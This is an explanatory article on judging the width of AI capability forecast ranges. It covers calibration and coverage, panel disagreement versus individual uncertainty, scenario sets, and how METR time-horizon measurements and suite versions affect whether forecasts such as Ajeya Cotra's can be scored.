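# How wide should AI capability forecasts be? Checking forecast ranges against realised progress

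## What a forecast range claims and how it can be wrong

A forecast range is the span between a low and a high value that a forecaster gives for a quantity at a stated date. People who forecast artificial intelligence (AI) give ranges for test scores, company revenue, the length of task a system can complete and the year a milestone will arrive. Forecasters often also give the probability that the outcome will fall inside the range, called its stated level. Once the outcomes are known, anyone can compare the stated levels with how often outcomes fell inside the ranges. Meteorologists and economists have done this for decades and developed most of the methods.

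This section uses an example from a public survey by the website AI Digest, which asked what the best score of any AI system on SWE-bench Verified would be by 31 December 2025. SWE-bench Verified is a test of 500 software problems from GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report faults, and a system's score is the percentage it resolves. The best score was 55.0% when the survey opened, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, and 71.7% after OpenAI announced its model o3.

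Suppose a forecaster answered "74% to 93%, with 80% probability, and most likely around 85%". Such an answer is usually read as percentiles. The 10th percentile is the value that the outcome has a 10% chance of falling below, according to the forecaster. Other percentiles work the same way, and the 50th is the median. An 80% interval normally runs from the 10th percentile to the 90th, so this forecaster gives a 10% chance to a score below 74%, a 10% chance to a score above 93%, and even odds to either side of 85%. The interval extends further below 85% than above it, which is reasonable because no score can exceed 100%. The low end could not sensibly be below 71.7%, the best score so far, because a best score to date never falls.

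The level of an interval matters as much as its two ends. The same beliefs, given as a 50% interval (25th to 75th percentile), would run from about 79% to 89%, because under a bell-shaped curve an 80% interval is 1.9 times as wide as a 50% one. Readers often have to guess the level. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* charts researchers' dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI), and because these were given at different levels, it uses extrapolation to convert them all to 80% intervals.

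### Centre and width

The best score at the end of 2025 was 80.9%, somewhat below the survey's median forecast of 88% and inside the invented interval. Judging whether the interval was a good one requires comparing more of the forecaster's ranges with outcomes. Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside their forecast ranges. Forecasters are well calibrated when their stated probabilities match observed frequencies, for example when about 80% of outcomes fall inside their 80% intervals.

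In an invented example, four forecasters each give 80% intervals for the same ten questions about benchmark scores. The first forecaster's intervals all extend 6 points either side of a middle value. The outcomes differ from those middle values by −9, −5, −4, −2, −1, +1, +2, +2, +5 and +11 points, so eight of the ten fall inside. The other three forecasters give worse ranges for the same outcomes.

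| Invented forecaster | Points either side of the middle | Outcomes inside | Outcomes below | Outcomes above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well set | 6 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Centred 6 points too low | 6 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Too narrow | 3 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Too wide | 12 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The second and third forecasters both have 50% coverage, but for different reasons. The second has a bias, tending to place the middle of the range too low. The third gets the middle right but shows overprecision, the habit of giving ranges narrower than one's knowledge supports. The second's misses all fell above the range, while the third's fell on both sides, which is how to tell the two errors apart. If the second forecaster widened every range from 6 to 9 points either side, coverage would rise to the promised 80%, but both remaining misses would still lie above the range, and the ranges would be 50% wider than necessary.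 Someone who looked only at coverage would widen these ranges even though the error is in where they are centred.

Whether a forecast range is too narrow depends on how large the forecaster's errors are. In *QuantSightBench*, Qin and Andriushchenko (2026) asked 11 language models for 90% intervals on 1,000 numerical questions drawn from the news. No model's intervals contained the outcome 90% of the time; the best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached 79.1%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave rather wide intervals, but they contained only 68.0% of outcomes, so a range can look wide and still be too narrow for the errors of the person or system that made it.

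The fourth forecaster in the table never misses, but perfect coverage is easy to achieve, since an interval of 0% to 100% would have it on every benchmark. Statisticians therefore also judge forecasts on sharpness, meaning how narrow they are, whatever the outcomes. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) gives the aim as "the sharper the better, subject to calibration" and illustrates it with simulated weather forecasters. An ideal forecaster knows today's conditions and gives a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 around the right centre. A "climatological" forecaster ignores today's conditions and gives the long-run distribution every day, with a standard deviation of about 1.4. Both are calibrated, and 80% intervals from either would have 80% coverage, but the climatological forecaster's intervals are about 40% wider because that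 forecaster doesn't use all the available information.

A set of forecasts can have the right coverage overall even when every forecast in it is biased or has the wrong width. Gneiting and his co-authors also simulate an example from the meteorologist Hamill, in which a master forecaster assigns each day's forecast at random to one of three students. One student centres every forecast half a unit too high, another centres every forecast half a unit too low, and the third centres forecasts correctly but gives a standard deviation 30% too large. The 80% intervals of the first two would cover about 75% of outcomes and those of the third about 90%, for a combined coverage of almost exactly 80%. A record of AI forecasts that mixes, say, benchmark scores with company revenues could hide faults in the same way, so it is worth checking each part separately before trusting the total.

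### What a single outcome can tell

An outcome inside a range is weak evidence that the width was right, because ranges of many other widths would also have contained it. Suppose a reader has an 80% interval from one of two forecasters and thinks each is equally likely to have written it. One forecaster's 80% intervals contain 80% of outcomes, while the other's are too narrow and contain only 50%. If the outcome falls inside the interval, the odds that the well-calibrated forecaster wrote it become 80 to 50, so the reader's probability for that forecaster should rise only from 50% to 62%.

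A miss moves the odds further, to 20 against 50, and leaves a 29% chance that the interval came from the well-calibrated forecaster. This is still weak evidence, because a good forecaster's 80% intervals should miss one time in five. A hit is even weaker evidence that the ranges are too wide. If the alternative is a forecaster whose intervals contain 98% of outcomes, a hit raises the chance that the interval came from that forecaster only from 50% to 55%.

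The size of a miss is also informative. In February 2025 ten people answered Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on SWE-bench Verified by December 31st* (2025), a question on a public forecasting platform. Their combined forecast had a median of 94.2% and a 50% interval from 90.5% to 96.9%. Outcomes often fall outside a 50% interval, but the 80.9% that AI Digest recorded was 9.6 points below the low end, or 1.5 times the interval's width. The forecast still gave some probability to low scores, with a 25% chance of a score under 90.5% and a 0.4% chance of one under 64.6%, so the outcome fell between those two percentiles. One question is not enough to tell whether the forecasters were too optimistic, were too sure of themselves, or made a sound forecast and were unlucky.

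### Three things that go by the name of range

So far, "range" has meant one forecaster's probability interval. Reports on AI also use the word for the spread of opinion across a panel and for a set of scenarios. Neither can be checked in the same way as a probability interval.

The Forecasting Research Institute's monthly survey of 339 experts collects enough detail to distinguish disagreement among experts from each expert's own uncertainty. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), which reports the survey, plots the 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 90th percentiles of the experts' median forecasts, and warns that these bands "are not confidence intervals". If the 25th percentile of the medians is 10%, a quarter of the experts gave a median of 10% or less, but this doesn't show how unsure any of them was. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts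 of AI timelines?* shades a similar band, the central half of individual experts' probability curves, to show the range of opinion.

The spread between panel members' forecasts can be much narrower or wider than each member's own uncertainty. In one invented panel, three members expect a benchmark score of 79%, 80% and 81%, each with a standard deviation of 8 points. Their medians span 2 points, but each member's 80% interval is about 20 points wide. In a second invented panel, three members expect 60%, 75% and 90%, each with a standard deviation of 3 points. Their medians span 30 points, but each member's 80% interval is just under 8 points wide.

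Forecasters who all extend the same published trend line will agree closely, even if the trend is unreliable. Different starting points also push forecasters' medians apart without making anyone less sure. Epoch AI noticed that some people who forecast SWE-bench Verified had started from the old best score of 55% and others from o3's 71.7%, because AI Digest updated the reference figures some weeks after the survey opened.

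There is a way to combine the two quantities. If one averages the members' probability distributions into a single pooled distribution, its variance (the square of the standard deviation) obeys an identity that *Uncertain and Asymmetric Forecasts* (2024) takes from the economists Zarnowitz and Lambros:

variance of the pooled forecast = average of the members' own variances + variance of the members' means.

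The first term is individual uncertainty and the second is disagreement. The pooled standard deviation is 8.0 points in the first invented panel, nearly all from individual uncertainty, and 12.6 points in the second, nearly all from disagreement. Across the questions on which Murphy and colleagues could measure both, 49% of the experts' total variation was within forecasters and 51% was between them. One of those questions asked what share of US ride-hailing trips autonomous vehicles would provide in 2030. The table gives 50% ranges, which cover the middle half of each distribution. In the second column, the range runs from the median of the members' own 25th percentiles to the median of their 75th percentiles.

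| Group | Middle half of members' medians | Typical member's own middle half | Middle half of pooled forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 10–40% | 8–35% | 7–46% |
| Superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts) | 3–25% | 4–20% | 3–25% |
| General public | 5–29% | 5–20% | 4–31% |

The first two columns are close for the experts, so confusing them would make little difference, but that is a coincidence of this question and this group. For the public, disagreement made up 66% of the variation, and the spread of medians is clearly wider than a typical member's own range. The pooled forecast is a legitimate probability distribution, and its coverage can be tested. But it represents the panel as a whole, so good coverage would not show that the individual members were well calibrated.

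A scenario range is a set of described futures, from slow to fast, without probabilities. In the same panel's "slow" scenario for 2030, AI is a widely useful assisting technology without transformative impact, while in its "rapid" scenario AI writes prize-worthy novels and does years of research in days. Taken alone, these descriptions have no probability level and therefore no coverage to check. Readers can judge afterwards which description came closest, but no outcome could show that the set was 20% too narrow.

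Adding percentages to scenarios turns them into a forecast if it is clear what the percentages refer to. Murphy and colleagues report that the average expert gave 23% to the rapid scenario and 28% to the slow one. But *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025) points out that the question asked what percentage of panelists would choose each scenario at the end of 2030. The objection is sound, because someone could be certain that 23% of panelists will pick "rapid" without believing that rapid progress has a 23% chance of happening.

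### The quantities that the ranges describe

A benchmark score, one of three common measures of AI capability in the forecasts, is usually the percentage of a fixed set of tasks that a system gets right. Scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, then steeply, then levelling off near the top, which can happen within months of a benchmark's release. A range of 20 points therefore means something different at a median of 50% than at a median of 90%.

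The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids the ceiling by putting many benchmarks on one scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which estimates a capability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark. A model scores 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals the model's capability. According to Epoch AI's *Impact report 2025*, the index draws on more than three dozen benchmarks and needs at least four scores per model. The index's units have no everyday meaning.

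METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes at a given success rate. Task length is the time a skilled human would take. The success rate is 50% unless stated otherwise. METR also publishes an 80% time horizon, where 80% is the success rate on tasks and is unrelated to an 80% forecast interval. Time horizons have grown by repeated doubling, so forecasters do better to think of a range for them as a factor ("between half and twice the median") than as a number of hours either side of the median.

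### What a wrong width costs

A forecast range that is too wide or too narrow has a cost, which the invented SWE-bench forecast can illustrate. Suppose a company would lose $20 million if AI systems passed 93% on the benchmark before it had built new checks on machine-written code. The checks cost $1 million and take a year to build. With an interval of 74% to 93%, the chance of passing 93% is 10% and the expected loss is $2 million, so the company should build the checks. Now suppose the company instead uses a forecaster with the same median but intervals half as wide. If the tail follows a bell curve, the chance of passing 93% drops to about 0.5% and the expected loss to $0.1 million, so the company doesn't build them. If the wider interval was accurate, the company has saved $1 million but unknowingly taken on an expected loss of $2 million.

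If the narrow interval was accurate instead, the wide one leads the company to spend 1 million to avert an expected loss of 100,000. The extra width makes the company overspend, even though width is sometimes treated as the cautious choice. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) makes the general point that a forecast must be calibrated to deserve trust, but can still be uninformative if it isn't sharp.

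A wide range also makes it harder to choose between plans that suit different futures. If the company should hire more human reviewers at scores below 80% and reorganise around automated review above 90%, an interval from 74% to 93% does not rule out either plan. That interval may accurately reflect what anyone knew at the start of 2025. If so, a narrower one would not help the company choose well, and it would do better to look for a plan it can reverse halfway through the year.

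## Stating the range and fixing the outcome so that they can be compared

In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at METR, predicted the longest 50% time horizon that any AI system would reach by the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, her 20th percentile about 15 hours and her 80th about 40. Within weeks, METR measured Claude Opus 4.6, a new Anthropic model, at about 12 hours, with ten months of the year left. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra concluded that her forecast had been much too conservative and guessed that the true figure would pass 100 hours by December. But the 95% confidence interval around METR's 12-hour measurement ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which contains her whole range from the 20th to the 80th percentile.

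Whether her range is judged correct depends on the pace of AI progress, but also on which version of METR's test the scorer uses, which date they choose, and how much measurement error they allow for. Forecasters can settle most of these choices before the outcome is known, when nobody can tell whom a rule will favour.

### Writing the question down

Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, lists what a dated forecast should report, including the benchmark version, the exact model with its tools and computing budget, and a scoring method that the forecaster fixes in advance. The invented example below shows what an entry might look like for a question like Cotra's.

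| What to fix | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Measure | 50% time horizon, METR's central estimate |
| Version | Time Horizon 1.1 task suite, with METR's analysis as of 3 March 2026 |
| Systems that count | Public models released by 31 December 2026 |
| Test conditions | METR's own runs, with the tools and limits METR chooses |
| Source and reading date | METR's tracker page as it stands on 31 March 2027 |
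| If METR changes the suite | Use a 1.1 value if METR publishes one; otherwise convert with a published link between the versions |
| If METR gives only a lower bound | Score only the percentiles that the bound settles |

Each line addresses a problem that has already occurred. METR replaced version 1.0 of its suite two weeks after Cotra's forecast. METR (2026) increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes and a 2023 version of GPT-4's fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes, although neither model had changed.

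Test conditions affect results even when the tasks stay the same. METR moved to new evaluation software, which changed the scaffold, the program that gives a model its tools and runs it step by step. With the new software, GPT-4o's time horizon on the old tasks fell from 9.2 minutes to 6.0, and o3's fell from 94 to 78. METR thinks those two models performed slightly better with the old scaffold.

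A forecast question needs to specify whether a model counts from its release or from the publication of its time horizon. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025, but METR's tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, did not include it until 19 December. A question about the longest horizon at the end of November would have resolved to Claude Opus 4.5's 289 minutes by release date, but to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 173 minutes by publication date. METR also skips some models. At one point the tracker listed Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3 as recent models without a time horizon, so a rule that refers to "the best model" needs to allow for the possibility that METR has not measured it.

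A forecast of "time horizon" is also too vague unless it specifies a set of tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents succeeded at 46% of its own research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and at 35% of those that would take four to eight hours. These estimates put the 50% time horizon on those tasks at a few hours at most, whereas METR had measured 12 hours on its own suite eight months earlier.

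The 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles are a sensible minimum for stating a range. Without the median, a scorer has to guess where the forecast was centred, which makes it hard to tell bias from wrong width. Cotra gave her 20th and 80th percentiles, which make a 60% interval. To compare it with other people's 80% intervals, a scorer has to assume a shape for the tails. Assuming a normal distribution on a logarithmic scale gives an 80% interval of about 11 to 51 hours, though Cotra did not state those endpoints herself.

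### Choosing a scale

Cotra's range of 15 to 40 hours is nearly symmetric around its median of 24 hours on a logarithmic scale, where every doubling takes up the same distance. The median is 1.6 times the lower end, and the upper end is 1.7 times the median. The range looks lopsided in hours because it extends 9 hours below the median and 16 hours above it.

The logit scale is the usual choice for percentage scores. The logit of a score is the natural logarithm of its odds, which is the share of tasks passed divided by the share failed. A score of 80% has odds of 4 to 1 and a logit of 1.39. The scale stretches the regions near 0% and 100%, where a few points can represent a large proportional change in the odds.

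| Range (low, median, high) | Below and above the median, plain scale | Below and above, transformed scale |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra: 15, 24, 40 hours | 9 and 16 hours | 0.68 and 0.74 doublings |
| Invented score: 64%, 80%, 90% | 16 and 10 points | 0.81 and 0.81 logits |
| Invented SWE-bench forecast from the previous section: 74%, 85%, 93% | 11 and 8 points | 0.69 and 0.85 logits |

The last range is skewed downwards in points and upwards in logits. Both descriptions are correct, but the choice of scale matters when someone adjusts the range. Doubling its width in points gives 63% to 101%, whose upper end is impossible, while doubling it in logits gives 59% to 97%. The scale also affects how large a miss looks. An outcome of 12 hours would fall below the low end of Cotra's range by 12% of the range's width measured in hours, or 23% measured in doublings. A scorer who picks the scale after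 seeing the outcome can make the miss look smaller.

Some doublings of task length are harder for AI than others, even though a logarithmic scale shows them as equal steps. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for AI was almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere, so the tenfold increase from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier than the one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This supports using the logarithmic scale for forecasts in the tens of hours, as far as tasks of that length exist. But forecast errors from the years when horizons were a few minutes long may be a poor guide for judging today's ranges.

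Logits aren't inherently the right scale for scores, either. Costa compared six systems on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, and on its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. He fitted a line from old scores to new ones, where a slope of 1 means that every system's score shifts by the same amount. The slope was 0.98 in logits and 1.31 in percentages, so the new test widened the differences between systems in percentages but barely changed them in logits. A forecaster should therefore state the scale along with the range, and a scorer would do well to check whether the verdict changes on another scale.

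### Making scenarios testable

Scenario sets need more work before anyone can compare them with an outcome, as two from 2026 show. The OECD's *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (2026), by Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, sets out four scenarios, in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates by 2030. They range from a plateau near today's capabilities to systems that broadly surpass humans, and according to the news site The Northlines, the paper presents all four as plausible. The paper defines levels of capability using the OECD's own AI Capability Indicators, which are still in a trial version.

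The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes three trajectories, in which AI progress has slowed, continued at the same rate or accelerated sharply. Its five scenarios fall within these trajectories and also differ in areas such as adoption, security and jobs. For example, progress slows in both "Slow Burn" and "Open Frontier", but AI causes much more disruption in the second.

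Neither set can be scored as published. The OECD's judgement that all four scenarios are plausible would be true whichever one came about. The UK authors treat likelihoods as out of scope and expect the real future to mix elements of several scenarios. They also leave out any policy intervention by the UK government, so that departments can test policies against the scenarios. The scenarios therefore describe a world that the government is trying to avoid, and a mismatch in 2030 could mean that policy had worked. None of this is a fault in a planning tool, but it rules out citing either set later as a forecast that came true.

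To turn such a set into a forecast, someone has to choose an indicator, draw boundaries that leave no gaps or overlaps, and assign probabilities. The three UK trajectories are a better basis than the five stories because they differ in capability alone. The table uses their published descriptions, and everything else in it is invented. The indicator is the share of 200 listed cognitive tasks on which the best AI system outscores a typical professional at the end of 2030.

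| Trajectory | Published description | Invented test result | Invented probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowed | Outperforms humans at a minority of cognitive tasks | Below 50% | 30% |
| Continued | Matches most humans at most cognitive tasks, outperforms them in certain domains | 50% to 95% | 50% |
| Taken off | Outperforms expert humans at virtually all cognitive tasks | Above 95% | 20% |

Even this small exercise requires decisions that the published text leaves open. The descriptions compare AI with "humans", then "most humans", then "expert humans", but a single indicator has to use one of these. The probabilities also show only that the 10th percentile is below 50% and the 90th is above 95%, which is less information than a range would give. A forecaster who wants an 80% interval should give the percentiles of the indicator directly and use the scenario names as labels for parts of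 the scale.

The OECD's four names raise a further difficulty because they describe rates of change. A time horizon that doubles at a steady pace "continues" on a logarithmic scale but "accelerates" when measured in hours. The forecaster would have to fix the scale, the past period used as a baseline, and how far growth must fall below that baseline to count as slowing.

One result in 2030 would still be weak evidence of how good the probabilities were. The UK set could provide more results, because it rates each of six uncertainties, such as capability and adoption, from 1 to 5. A forecaster could define the five levels of each uncertainty in advance, give a probability for each level, and have a named panel rate the uncertainties every year until 2030. The ratings would be correlated, but they would test the forecast far better than a single choice of scenario.

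### Combining several forecasters

A published range often combines several people's answers, and the choice of method for combining them can affect the range's width more than the choice of people. One method averages each percentile, so the panel's 10th percentile is the average of the members' 10th percentiles. The other averages the members' probability distributions, so if one member of a two-person panel gives a 20% chance to horizons under 10 hours and the other gives 0%, the panel gives 10%.

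Suppose one forecaster gives a median time horizon of 12 hours, with an 80% interval from 8 to 18, and another gives a median of 48 hours, with an 80% interval from 32 to 72. Both forecasts are bell curves on a logarithmic scale, and each interval runs from the median divided by 1.5 to the median multiplied by 1.5.

| | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| First forecaster | 8 hours | 12 | 18 |
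| Second forecaster | 32 | 48 | 72 |
| Percentiles averaged in hours | 20 | 30 | 45 |
| Percentiles averaged on a logarithmic scale | 16 | 24 | 36 |
| Distributions averaged | 9 | 24 | 63 |

Averaging percentiles on the logarithmic scale gives a panel range with the same ratio between its ends as each member's range. It is centred on 24 hours, which both members think very unlikely. If one takes both distributions at face value, the outcome has only an 18% chance of falling within the panel's supposed 80% range of 16 to 36 hours. Averaging the distributions instead preserves the disagreement and widens the range from a factor of 2.25 between its ends to a factor of nearly 7. It also gives the same answer in hours as in logarithms, unlike averaging percentiles.

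If every member is well calibrated, each interval already allows for the chance that the others are right, so averaging distributions adds the disagreement on top and makes the panel's range too wide. That method works better when the members' ranges are too narrow. Here the two intervals don't overlap, so at least one must miss the outcome, and the disagreement is a reason to distrust the stated widths. When members' medians are close and their widths are similar, the two methods give nearly the same range. A panel should name its method in advance and keep the members' own ranges, so that a later scorer can tell whether a miss came from the members' forecasts or from the way they were combined.

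### The outcome is a measurement too

However carefully a forecaster states the range, somebody still has to measure the outcome. METR runs each model several times on every task and fits a curve for the probability of success:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(ln h − ln t))),

where t is the task's length, h is the model's 50% time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The estimate of h is reliable when the suite has plenty of tasks on both sides of it. For the strongest models it doesn't. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in version 1.1 take eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of those. Cotra counted 19 software engineering tasks above eight hours, of which Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least once.

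With so few failures among the long tasks, the fit depends heavily on results from other tasks. METR (2026) tested this by recalculating the horizon as if Opus 4.6 had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The altered record was strictly better than the real one, but the estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 because the curve could now drop more steeply. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) quotes METR's David Rein describing the measurement as "extremely noisy".

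Until 3 March 2026, METR's fit also mistakenly penalised steep slopes, which made the curves too shallow and raised the estimated horizons of the strongest models. Removing the penalty lowered recent values by up to 20%. The next table gives several estimates for Opus 4.6 and shows where each would fall in Cotra's forecast if it were the year-end outcome.

| Estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% time horizon | Percentile of Cotra's forecast |
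|---|---|---|
| As first published, 20 February | about 14.5 hours | 19th |
| After the correction of 3 March | 12 hours | 12th |
| Adjusted for noise in task lengths | 7 hours 38 minutes | 2nd or 3rd |
| Private tasks only | 7 hours 11 minutes | 2nd |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for noise | 5 hours 20 minutes | below the 1st |

The bottom three rows come from METR's own checks. Opus 4.6 did especially well on a handful of tasks that METR had made public, and leaving out the public tasks cuts its horizon by 40%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR suspects that a few tasks carry a lot of weight. The noise adjustment is more speculative. METR found that researchers' guesses at task length were within a factor of four of the true length only about 80% of the time. It added more noise of the same kind to the data, found that the horizons rose, and extrapolated back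 to zero noise. For Opus 4.6, it could not rule out any reduction between 0% and 60%.

Other adjustments raise the estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a LessWrong user's November reanalysis of METR's data, reports that accounting for humans' failed attempts raises horizons by 28% to 47%. Including the uncertainty in human times widens the confidence intervals by only 14%. But if METR's human testers were systematically faster or slower than the typical skilled person, by as much as individuals differ from one another, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3.

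An error of that last kind may do little harm to a comparison. If METR's readings are 2.3 times too high for every model, a forecast based on its past readings has the same error. The two errors cancel when the forecast is compared with a new reading from the same suite, but not when the suite changes.

To measure how much changed between versions 1.0 and 1.1, Costa took seven models that METR had tested on both and fitted a line from old horizons to new ones on a logarithmic scale. The slope was 1.206, with a 95% interval from 1.021 to 1.390, so a doubling on the old suite corresponds to a factor of about 2.3 on the new one. Cotra started from a version 1.0 reading. If her range belongs to that version, the ratio between its ends should be raised from 2.7 to about 3.3 before comparing it with a 1.1 reading, and the interval on the slope gives a ratio between 2.7 and 3.9. Seven models are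 few, as Costa acknowledges, and detecting a 10% departure from a simple shift would take roughly 31. His method also treats the old readings as free of error, which tends to make the estimated slope too shallow. I would not use 1.206 as a precise conversion factor, but it is good evidence that ranges don't carry over unchanged from one version to the other.

The same audit shows that 52 of the 71 quantitative results (73%) in Costa's record, which runs to 12 August 2026, come from version 1.1 of METR's suite. Costa chose systems for an analysis that needed METR's measurements, so this share doesn't describe the whole field. Even so, if the suite is inaccurate, dozens of measured outcomes are inaccurate for the same reason, and a forecaster's many apparent misses may amount to only one.

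On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its tracker, with a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current task suite. Its next large update came on 20 November, when *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented new evaluations of public models. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds more open-ended work and tasks that would take humans far longer than the original ones. Measuring above 16 hours requires longer tasks, but adding them also changes the measuring instrument. METR (2026) had cautioned in January that the distribution behind its tasks is loosely defined, so different reasonable ways of extending it could produce quite different trends.

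### Adding measurement error to the forecast

When a forecast concerns the true horizon and the scorer has only a noisy reading, the reading will stray from the median for two reasons. If the two errors are independent, their variances add:

variance of the reading around the median = variance of the forecast + variance of the measurement.

To apply this to Cotra's range, suppose that no later model had beaten Opus 4.6 by the end of the year. Her 60% interval, from 15 to 40 hours, spans 1.42 doublings. A 60% interval under a bell curve is 1.68 standard deviations wide, so her standard deviation is 0.84 doublings. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.6, from 5.3 to 66 hours, spans 3.64 doublings. A 95% interval is 3.92 standard deviations wide, so METR's standard deviation is 0.93 doublings. The squares of the two standard deviations, 0.71 and 0.86, add up to 1.57, and the square root of that sum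 gives a combined standard deviation of 1.25 doublings.

By this calculation, a reading should have had a 60% chance of falling between about 12 and 50 hours. The reading of 12 hours moves from the 12th percentile to the 21st, just inside the widened range. But METR's interval extends much further above 12 hours than below it. If the true horizon was longer than the reading, the upper half of the interval is the relevant one, and using only that half puts 12 hours at the 25th percentile.

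Adding measurement noise to the range is right only for a forecast of the true horizon. Someone forecasting the number METR will publish should already have allowed for noise, so adding it again would count it twice. METR's interval is also too wide for forecasts of published numbers, because it shows how much the estimate might change with an entirely new set of tasks, while the published numbers all come from largely the same set. These forecasts need to allow for chance variation between runs, later corrections and changes of version. They also need to allow for an upward bias, because the longest of several noisy estimates is likely to be too high by chance.

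Allowing for measurement error makes the check fairer to the forecaster but less informative. Here it more than doubles the variance, so a measured value inside the wider band is only weak evidence about whether the original range was good.

### When to record "cannot be scored"

When the outcome is measured too imprecisely, a scorer can sensibly record a forecast as neither a hit nor a miss. If we treat METR's interval for Opus 4.6 as a probability distribution around 12 hours, the true time horizon had about a 60% chance of being below Cotra's range, a 32% chance of being inside it and an 8% chance of being above it. A scorer could require, say, 80% confidence in one of these three positions before recording it. The threshold is a convention, but choosing it in advance stops scorers from excusing only the misses they dislike.

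The same entry applies when the named source publishes no result by the deadline, or when the test has changed and too few systems have taken both versions to link the two sets of scores. For Cotra's forecast, any link would depend on the models that METR measured on both its old suite and its November one.

Sometimes only part of a range can be scored. If the evidence at the end of 2026 supports only "at least 16 hours", the outcome is above Cotra's 20th percentile, and the lower end of her range can be scored as a pass. That evidence would not settle whether the outcome is above her 80th percentile, at 40 hours, so the record should show the upper end as unscored.

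Unscored forecasts should stay in the record, with the reason they were not scored, because they are not a random sample. Tests hit their ceilings when AI systems improve quickly, so the missing outcomes are mostly high. If a scorer drops these forecasts, the record loses many of the worst misses among forecasts that were too low, which makes both the centres and the widths of the forecast ranges look better than they were.

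## Scoring the ranges once outcomes are known

If all seven of a forecaster's 80% intervals contain the outcome, that is only weak evidence that the intervals were too wide. A well-calibrated forecaster would get seven hits out of seven about 21% of the time (0.8⁷), assuming the hits are independent.

### Counting hits

That calculation is a simple case of the binomial test. If each of n independent outcomes has a probability p of falling inside its interval, the probability of exactly k hits is

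P(k) = [n! / (k! (n − k)!)] × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k).

To check whether intervals are too narrow, a scorer sets p to the stated level and adds up the probabilities of every number of hits from zero to the number observed. The "too narrow" forecaster in the first section's invented example had five hits in ten. With a true coverage of 80%, the probability of five or fewer hits would have been 3.3%, below the conventional 5% limit. Six hits would not have been enough to reject good calibration, because a forecaster with 80% coverage gets six or fewer 12% of the time.

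A test's power is the probability that it detects an error of a given size. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, the number of outcomes needed is approximately

n = [(1.96 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁)]²,

where p₀ is the stated level and p₁ is the true coverage. To tell 80% from 60%, this gives ((0.784 + 0.412) / 0.2)², or about 36.

| True coverage of "80%" intervals | Independent outcomes needed |
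|---|---|
| 50% | about 16 |
| 60% | about 36 |
| 70% | about 137 |
| 90% | about 107 |
| 95% | about 42 |

With 36 outcomes, a scorer could call the intervals too narrow if 24 or fewer outcomes fell inside them. Using this rule, the scorer would wrongly fault a well-calibrated forecaster 4% of the time and correctly fault one with 60% coverage 84% of the time. A forecaster who gives one range per quarter would need nine years to collect 36 outcomes, and 34 years to collect the 137 needed to detect a true coverage of 70%.

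The order of the hits matters as well as their number. For example, a forecaster's 80% intervals might always have the same width and contain all ten outcomes in a slow year but only six of ten in a fast year. Total coverage is exactly 80%, but the intervals were probably too wide in the slow year and too narrow in the fast one. In *Evaluating Interval Forecasts*, Christoffersen (1998) criticised economists for testing only total coverage while assuming that errors have the same spread at all times. In *Peter Christoffersen and Forecast Evaluation*, Diebold (2018) explains the central idea that hits must occur at the stated rate and be independent of one another, at least for forecasts that look one step ahead.

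Tests for clustered misses need long records too. Christoffersen and Pelletier (2004), in *Backtesting Value-at-Risk*, note that existing tests of financial risk forecasts have low power in samples of realistic size, and propose tests based on the number of days between misses. With only a handful of AI forecasts, it is more practical to list the misses by date and look for a period of fast progress that explains them.

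### Outcome percentiles

A count of hits treats an outcome in the middle of an interval the same as one just inside its edge. The outcome percentile keeps that information. If F is the forecaster's cumulative distribution, so that F(x) is the probability given to values up to x, the outcome percentile is

u = F(y),

where y is the outcome. Statisticians call it the probability integral transform, or PIT. Gneiting and colleagues trace the transform back at least to Karl Pearson in 1933, and its use for judging forecasts to A. P. Dawid in 1984.

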